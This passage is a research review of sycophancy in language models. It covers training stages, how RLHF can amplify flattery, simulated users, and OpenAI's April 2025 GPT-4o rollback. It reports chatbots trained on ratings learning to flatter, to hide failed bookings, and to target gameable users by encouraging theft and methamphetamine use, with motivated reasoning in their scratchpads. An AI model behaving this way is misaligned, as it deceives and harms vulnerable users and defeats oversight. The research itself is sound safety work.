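and a suggestion's push as the amount by which it reduces this gap. The answer changes to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Take two models choosing between two options, one giving its own answer a probability of 73% and the other 95%. Their gaps are about 1 and 2.9. A push of 2 lowers the first model's probability to 27%, so it changes its answer, while the second model stays at about 72% and doesn't. The second model looks less sycophantic, but the suggestion moved both by the same amount.

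They applied this measure to 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from base model to release, using multiple-choice questions. All the base models deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training, meaning everything developers do after the base model, often made these differences larger but rarely reversed them. The direction stayed the same in 196 of 200 comparisons.

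The tendency to give way to the user during a conversation had a different origin. When the user objected without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user proposed a different answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had initially answered correctly.

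The evidence shows that post-training causes some sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, as the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the model was most sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced the sycophancy. In the OLMo 2 family, sycophancy grew at every stage.

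Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared the stages more directly in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues, whether it agrees with the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table averages the scores on each test over the three models.

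| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned model was at least 92% as sycophantic as the preference-trained one, though a score of 50% on the opinion test is neutral. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the examples that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy came from fine-tuning.

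These results count against the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. But human approval may have indirectly influenced these models, because developers used larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training to write many of the fine-tuning examples. A small model that imitates a flattering chatbot can learn to flatter without being trained on ratings itself. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the makers of the commercial models don't publish their training data.

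The preference data favored sycophancy. In all three model families, the responses that raters chose activated the models' representation of sycophancy more strongly on average than the responses they rejected. The three models learned directly from comparisons, without reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, so the results may not apply to every form of RLHF.

Studies may also disagree because they use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways of measuring it and note that researchers don't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations. The outputs were so similar that a program given only the text identified the mode correctly 57.8% of the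 time, but the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward.

### When RLHF makes sycophancy worse

RLHF can amplify a tendency that began earlier. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which it does. In the standard mathematical account, RLHF looks for high reward while staying close to the model it started from. Its ideal result is

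$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, which may already be fine-tuned, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. When a user states a false belief, training therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing responses have a higher average factor than correcting ones, and decreases it if they have a lower one.

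A small preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose an agreeing response over an otherwise equal correction 56% of the time, which corresponds to the largest effect in the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed. In the usual formula for reward models, this makes the agreeing response worth $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$ more. If the model agreed with the user's false belief 20% of the time before RLHF, and all agreeing responses earn the same reward as each other, as do all corrections, the result is:

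| Strength of optimization (β) | Agreement if raters slightly favour agreement | Agreement if raters slightly favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 16% |
| 5 | 46% | 7% |
| 10 | 74% | 2% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why raters who mildly prefer agreement can produce a model that agrees most of the time. If raters slightly prefer disagreement, the same training nearly eliminates agreement. The training also has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief.

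Average reward may not predict whether training makes a model more sycophantic, because responses vary in reward. When training optimizes strongly for reward, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can affect the model more than the average does. The model could then become more sycophantic even though the reward model usually scores corrections higher.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they chose the highest-scoring of several responses from another model, sycophancy rose on these prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

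A reward model can favour correction on most prompts and agreement on a large minority, so the overall effect of optimization depends on which prompts the researchers use. This could explain why optimization had mixed effects in earlier studies, and it fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that preference training raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

### The user as rater

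Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer agreement. With live user ratings, the person who writes the prompt is nearly always the rater. They did not test the conjecture, but it is relevant to Lambert's open question of whether annotators should rate answers to their own prompts.

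In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when a chatbot takes their side. They first compared advice from 11 widely used models with advice from people. On general questions, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models endorsed them "on average 47% more".

That could mean 57% if the increase is relative or 86% if it is in percentage points. The second reading is more likely, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure. It uses the same kind of label for 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The human figure for those posts is 0% by definition, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. On general questions, the models therefore probably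 endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

The human advice came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit replies, which may be blunter than a friend's advice. But the models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements describing deception, irresponsibility and other potentially harmful behaviour, so the result doesn't depend only on the comparison with human advice.

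Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault and read a response that either took their side or did not. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

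| Effect of the sycophantic response, on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the responses at random, the results are good evidence that sycophancy caused these differences. However, the researchers measured what people intended to do about their conflicts, and those intentions may not last.

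The experiments did not train a model on these ratings, but they show that users rate flattering advice higher even when it makes them less willing to apologize. RLHF can learn from that gap, and a few points on a quality scale would be enough if training optimized strongly for them. The average also hides differences between people, which matter if a model can identify who likes flattery most. OpenAI had a related problem when it gave users' thumbs-up ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o.

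Sycophancy remains common in recent open models. The three that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 abandoned correct answers about half the time under pressure and sided with the user on most questions of opinion. Cheng and colleagues published a broad comparison of large commercial chatbots in 2025, but the companies have since replaced many of those models. Newer studies that track sycophancy through training need a saved copy of the model from every stage. The makers of the leading commercial models don't release these copies, so the studies can't show whether today's leading chatbots flatter people less than those of 2025 did.

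## Can a language model learn which users are easy to please or deceive?

A language model can learn to flatter or deceive a small group of users while treating everyone else properly, at least in simulations. Williams and colleagues showed this by training chatbots on ratings from other language models that acted as users. Training on annotators' judgments is less likely to teach a chatbot to single out users in this way, because the chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

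### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The current chatbot talked to thousands of simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations for them, and no training run used the same one twice.
2. A language model playing the user rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
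3. The software gave a thumbs-up to the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the lowest-rated sixteenth.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusted the chatbot to fit these labels, and the adjusted chatbot began the next round.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then studied the highest-rated version because a company would probably choose that one. Real users give feedback only occasionally, and language models were very bad at imitating this, so they converted each rating into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

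Standard RLHF needs comparisons between two answers to the same message, which users rarely provide. KTO can learn from single replies with a label. For a reply $y$ in conversation $x$, it measures how much more likely the reply has become than it was under a reference version of the model:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then gives the reply a value of $\sigma(\beta(r-z))$ if the label is thumbs-up and $\sigma(\beta(z-r))$ if it is thumbs-down. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $z$ is roughly how far the model's replies in general have moved from the reference version. $\beta$, which was 0.1 in most runs, sets how quickly the value levels off. Training raises these values, which makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely.

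Williams and colleagues don't think the choice of algorithm matters much. In early experiments, they trained the chatbot only to imitate the highest-rated conversations, and it learned similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Four settings

At first, all the simulated users were gameable, meaning that the chatbot could get good ratings from them by harmful or deceptive means.

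| Setting | Situation | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is strongly tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, theft or drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Bookings | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | No mention of an error | To claim success, put the user off booking, or ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong |
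| Advice on risky acts | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time | The user trying it, because the simulation then gave them a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asked for approval to take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot described this as borrowing against future winnings and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

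The original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations, apart from some of the requests for advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, because KTO can reinforce only replies that the chatbot produces, and safety training had made harmful ones rare. KTO seems to have amplified small differences between mostly acceptable replies, so the chatbot's behaviour became more extreme as training continued.

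In the advice setting, unlike the others, the chatbot's first reply can influence how the user rates the second. The software scored each two-turn conversation by its average rating, so the first reply also got credit for putting the user in a good mood before the second. A chatbot trained only on the immediate rating of each reply would have had no incentive to influence later ratings.

Williams and colleagues avoid calling this behaviour "feedback tampering", Everitt and colleagues' term, because the term suggests a deeper, more lasting change in the user, such as a change in values. Their chatbots mostly exploited what the simulated users already liked or could not see.

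### When only 2% of users are gameable

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Each user had a short profile, like the notes some chatbots keep about earlier conversations. Gameable users, described in their profiles as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings for validation. The other profiles described independent people, who gave high ratings for advice against the harmful act.

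Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still advising the rest properly. It treated gameable users about as badly as it did when they were more common.

To check that the profile caused the difference, the researchers changed only the character traits in it. In one test, a restaurant owner who had not used methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. When the profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot told him to take the dose. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot praised him for staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation.

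These invented ratings show why training favours this behaviour and why it is hard to notice. Suppose gameable users rate validation 0.9 and sound advice 0.4 on average, while other users rate validation 0.2 and sound advice 0.8.

| What the chatbot does | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.792 |
| Validates everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
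| Validates only gameable users | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.802 |

Validating everyone would lower the ratings sharply, and the company would notice at once. Targeting gives the highest average rating, but only 0.01 above honest advice for everyone. If the average were the share of users who pressed thumbs-up, the company would need about 25,000 ratings for each version to distinguish the two reliably, and it would then see targeting as a slight improvement.

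Even a gain this small can drive learning, because training adjusts the chatbot's behaviour in particular kinds of conversation, and in conversations with gameable users the gain is 0.5. Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of such conversations matters more than their share of the total. They compare this to how a language model can learn to discuss Paris even when less than 5% of its training text is about Paris.

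### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots for toxic language with a published test, and for sycophancy with two of the tests that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had used, one for biased answers and one for biased feedback. In the toxicity test, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times.

Scores rose slightly for chatbots trained only on gameable users in the therapy and politics settings. They stayed about the same after training on bookings, and sycophancy scores improved after training on advice about risky acts. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model.

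The harmful behaviour carried over to kinds of problem that were not in the training, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained to give advice on risky acts also lied consistently about failed bookings. The tests therefore seem to have missed fairly general harmful behaviour rather than narrow habits.

For the targeted chatbot, the likely reason is that the test questions contained no signs of a gameable user. In a discussion of the paper, a reader proposed rerunning the tests with a gameable user's traits added to every question. The researchers expected much worse scores but had not yet tried it. The reader also asked whether a company could run such tests on each user's stored profile. The researchers thought this would be cheap enough but would catch only some of the harmful behaviour.

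An automated judge that read the chatbot's conversations could recognize open encouragement of drug use or theft. It was less reliable when the chatbot only discouraged a booking or left out a risk. The judge also needed conversations similar to those used in training, which outside testers may not have.

### Reasoning that justifies the reply

Some language models write out their reasoning before they reply, and researchers hope to detect bad behaviour by reading it. Williams and colleagues tried this with a chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were gameable. They gave it a private scratchpad, which it had not used during training, and told it to keep asking why it had each of its goals.

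The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In the most extreme test, according to the profile, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot usually recommended the drug anyway, and in one scratchpad it wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". In one of 20 attempts, the reasoning led the chatbot to advise against the drug. The researchers did not see this in any other test.

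Instead of openly planning to exploit the user, the model usually gave a sincere-sounding argument about the user's wellbeing. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding justifications for what one already wants to do. Training had changed the model's reasoning even though it rewarded only the replies.

In rare cases, the chatbot wrote in its scratchpad about exploiting the user's weaknesses or gaining control over them. These passages are weak evidence that it had such a plan. The researchers had used very forceful instructions because milder ones produced vague reasoning, and repeated questions about deeper motives may have prompted the chatbot to invent some. Earlier work had also found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The evidence for targeting is that the chatbot replied differently to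 otherwise identical users, which is true regardless of what the scratchpad meant.

### Larger models

Williams and colleagues also trained three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama. Problematic behaviour increased significantly in these models too, although the researchers had spent less time tuning the training for them. The results are therefore not limited to one model or size, but the researchers' examples of targeting come from Llama.

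### Are the simulated users realistic?

The researchers wrote the gameable users' preferences themselves. In the conversations about overspending, for instance, they told the rating model that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot learns from such users but doesn't show whether they exist.

Other parts of the simulation also made gaming easier. The booking tool always failed, and the booking chatbot's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot did not have to discover that it could hide errors. In the advice setting, users who tried something harmful always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often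 it does.

Their main reply is that only a few real users need to resemble the simulated ones. They note that users are limited in what they can see and foresee, that some people like validation, and that a few may deliberately reward harmful replies. They add that training a chatbot on real people's ratings in these settings could be unethical, and they cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from human evaluators. That evidence is weaker than it looked in 2024, because the chatbot in that experiment had little chance to earn approval by giving correct answers.

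The number of ratings in a real product makes their reply more convincing. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot, a tenth of which had received a heart. If 2% of those hearts came from gameable users, that would be 2,000 hearts, but most would probably be for harmless responses, since even gameable users rarely ask for approval of a theft.

### How clear do the cues have to be?

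A chatbot can target gameable users only if it can recognize them, and a profile that describes someone as gullible makes this easy. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four other versions of the therapy setting:

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| No profile, but fairly clear signs in the user's message | The chatbot learned to target them faster than with profiles |
| No profile, and only faint signs in the message | It struggled with one turn of conversation but managed with two |
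| Nothing in the opening message, only later replies | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |
| A liking for red, while other users liked blue | It learned faster than with profiles of gullible people |

The colour experiment shows that the cue need not be related to vulnerability. A chatbot could learn to treat people badly because of a hobby or a turn of phrase that happened to be common among users who rewarded bad advice. Williams and colleagues think a description such as "gullible" may even have slowed learning, because it prompted the original model to be more careful.

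But half the users were gameable in these experiments, and weak cues are far more useful when gameable users are common. Take the invented ratings again, and let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot can tell about them. Validation earns a higher rating on average if

$$0.9q + 0.2(1-q) \;>\; 0.4q + 0.8(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 0.55. If half of all users are gameable, a cue only has to be slightly more common among them than among others, by a factor of 1.2. If 2% are gameable, the factor has to be about 59.

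With identical opening messages, harmful conversations were 3.75 times as common with gameable users as with others. If the chatbot could distinguish the two groups no better than this ratio implies, validation would not increase its expected reward in a population with 2% gameable users. Williams and colleagues also expected the error rates to change with the share of gameable users. Their experiments show that chatbots can target a small minority when the cues are clear and a large group when the cues are faint, but not that a chatbot would target a small minority when the cues are faint.

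A chatbot could identify gameable users by combining many weak cues from a long conversation or a stored profile. If six independent traits were each twice as common among gameable users as among others, the combination of all six would be 64 times as common. Real traits are correlated, so a chatbot would need more than six to reach that ratio, but a product that remembers months of conversation may have enough.

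The main experiments used conversations of only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried training on up to ten, but the training became unstable and did not produce much more harm. They expect better algorithms to make long-term manipulation more effective. That prediction could fail if users who later regret a chatbot's advice give it bad ratings or stop using it. Short conversations leave out such reactions, so they may make gaming look more successful than it would be.

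### Personalization and selective harm

The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment personalized its answers by giving each group of users what that group rated highly, which is what companies hope to achieve when they train on user feedback. Cobot also learned what different people liked, but its designers gave it a separate policy for each user, whereas the chatbot was a single model that learned to divide its users into groups.

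They compare the result to a backdoor, a term from computer security for behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. An attacker usually plants a backdoor on purpose, but the training in the therapy experiment aimed only at better ratings, and the trigger was a description of a person. Users could even unintentionally train a chatbot to behave harmfully only toward people with their own profile.

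In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll distinguishes an individual's weaknesses from those that everyone shares. A chatbot can exploit an individual's weaknesses only if it has information about that person, so a company could limit this by limiting what the chatbot remembers. The company can't hide shared weaknesses, such as being unable to see a failed booking, because the chatbot learns about those from the ratings.

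Later studies have examined how chatbots use information about users, without training them on ratings. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that user profiles were associated with more agreement in several models. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was bad at building profiles from earlier conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems, which extract and store facts about the user, with giving the model the earlier conversation. Across five models and three memory systems, stored memories led to more sycophancy, and the extraction step accounted for a substantial part of the increase. *OP-Bench* (2026) treats sycophancy as a form of excessive personalization, which includes going along with a user's claims about past conversations that never happened.

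Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited the model to agree. They counted agreement as a fault only when the model should have corrected or doubted the user's claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message had the largest effect.

| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
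|---|---|
| Profile of this user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of this user, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 points |
| Long personal conversations, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long conversation about science and mathematics, no profile | −1.45 points |

A profile of a different person made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user's message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

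The models also agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because the grader considered the user's openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate.

These results show that models can treat people differently without having learned to do so from each group's ratings. A model may have learned more generally to fit its answers to whatever information it has about the user, and a profile gives it more information. A finding that a chatbot behaves worse with vulnerable people therefore doesn't by itself show that training on their feedback was the cause.

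Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for a preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings, and found only a weak one, mostly where agreement was appropriate. But the pattern depended on who was rating. In Chatbot Arena, people rate answers to their own messages. When those messages made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one was 23 percentage points higher than the share in which it was the less agreeable one. In a dataset from paid annotators in five countries, the difference was slightly negative. Raters also preferred validation more strongly in conversations with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Real ratings may therefore give a model an incentive to treat such users differently, although the researchers did not train a model on these datasets to see whether it would learn to.

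### Exploiting vulnerability on instruction

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a person's vulnerability once they have a reason to. They had 15 models act as customer-service assistants and asked each for advice on everyday choices between two options. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then secretly instructed it to promote the other.

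In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

A model might use whatever customers say about themselves, whether or not it reveals a weakness. The researchers therefore compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. If $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation to push the hidden goal, their measure of targeting is

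$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial trouble to do so. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the goal. Across the nine open models, the measure was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for financial trouble. It was slightly negative for customers who said they didn't understand such matters, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

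The business gave the models their goal in this study, and none learned it from ratings. But the study makes one part of the therapy result more plausible outside a simulation, because it shows that many models can already base an argument on a weakness the user has disclosed. Training on ratings would only have to make them do it more often.

### Has a deployed chatbot learned to target users?

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that users were vulnerable, and for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over important personal decisions.

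About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most often because Claude validated what the user already thought. The three risks together were more common the more vulnerable the user was. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

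These findings support two of Williams and colleagues' assumptions, that vulnerable people use chatbots and that users tend to approve of some conversations that could harm them. One in 300 is well below 2%, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues estimate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 300,000 of them would be with severely vulnerable users. Not all of those users would be gameable.

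The study does not show that Claude learned to target anyone. People in a crisis bring different problems and may ask for confirmation more insistently, so a chatbot that followed the same rule with everyone could still have riskier conversations with them. In most of the groups of conversations that could distort beliefs, users sought validation and built on it. People who want confirmation may also give more thumbs-up when they get it, which would explain the ratings without any selective training.

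Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They thought this training could have caused the behaviour in one of these cases. But their suspicion is based on a handful of incidents, and these chatbots may have differed from others in many ways, including how much safety training they had.

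None of these studies shows that a deployed chatbot has learned from ratings to single out gameable users. A developer could test for this with the measure that Jiang, Li and colleagues used, replacing "no goal" with the chatbot saved before training on user ratings and "goal" with the chatbot saved after it. Both versions would answer the same messages, with and without cues that the user is gameable. If harmful replies increased more after training for users with those cues than for users without them, the training would have taught the chatbot to target gameable users.

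## What happened when companies trained on live user feedback?

Chai, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each published an account of using feedback from the public to train a language model or choose between its answers. In every case, the signals the company tracked improved. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor also found unwanted behaviour. The companies decided what to measure and what to publish, so their accounts leave gaps that outsiders can only partly fill.

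### Chai's longer conversations

Chai is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to use the behaviour of Chai's users as a reward. The researchers counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, did not press the button that asks for a different reply, or both, and they trained reward models to predict these outcomes. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted score. The researchers did not train the chatbot itself on the scores, but they planned to do so next.

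They assigned new users to different versions and followed them for 30 days. The figures are changes compared with having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Fewer people returned to the version with the longest conversations than to either of the other two, so even two measures of engagement can favour different replies. Neither conversation length nor return rate measures whether the conversations benefited people. Irvine and colleagues state that such chatbots exist to be engaging and entertaining, and by that standard longer conversations were the intended result rather than feedback gaming.

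### An extra reward for GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. To prepare an update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in a single model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The company considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

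An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the total reward for a flattering answer minus that for a frank one. In the standard formula for RLHF, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of optimization. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time before training, $\beta$ is 10, and the main signal rewards flattery 0.25 less than frankness. Three proposed training changes would each add 0.1 to the reward for flattery.

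| Changes included | Δ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 2% |
| Any one | −0.15 | 5% |
| Any two | −0.05 | 13% |
| All three | +0.05 | 29% |

A team that tested each change separately might not notice flattery rising from 2% to 5%, but the model with the changes combined flatters in more than a quarter of its answers.

OpenAI has given no figures that would show whether its update worked this way. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

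### Why the tests favoured the update

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills, such as mathematics, coding and chat, and safety tests that mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of people. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's models were supposed to avoid it under the company's published guidelines.

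Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in more detail in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and used intelligence and safety tests to narrow them down to a handful. When they tried these on users, a version known inside the company as HH stood out. Four employees said people preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH "felt off". It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

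User approval therefore favoured flattery twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose HH. The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up by flattering people would do well on the test for the same reason it did in training. Although the test could have shown that users disliked the update, it could not have shown that they liked it for a bad reason.

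Choosing between versions in this way is also an outer loop, but one round of selection is little evidence that HH did well because it changed its users.

The accounts differ on how clearly the testers objected. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, but some testers worried more about changes in tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, staff had doubts, but the results from users outweighed them. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

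### From launch to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
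| Tuesday, April 29 | Published a short explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a longer one |

Users noticed the flattery at once. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust. People shared these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often the model behaved this way.

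The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, and described its responses as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries take this to include GG. They report that the company kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

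They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH, the April update, was fully in use for only about three days, and executives had been receiving strange emails from users since March, so the update cannot account for most of the cases. The reporting does not establish how much training on ratings contributed to the others.

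### How much did the thumbs-up reward contribute?

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, gave a similar answer to users on Reddit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined what went into HH and likewise found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's longer account of May 2 is more cautious. It lists several changes and adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so broadly.

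These explanations all come from people at OpenAI, so they do not independently confirm one another, but they fit the laboratory evidence that raters somewhat prefer responses that agree with them. The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the thumbs-up reward and measure how much sycophancy remains. OpenAI's two accounts include no such comparison. They also omit the weight of each reward, the size of the gains in the A/B test and any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. There is good evidence that users' ratings contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

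It is also unclear how new the use of these ratings was. On the day of the longer account, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he was surprised OpenAI seemed not to have used them this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first explanation describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The update may have changed how training used the ratings, or how much they counted.

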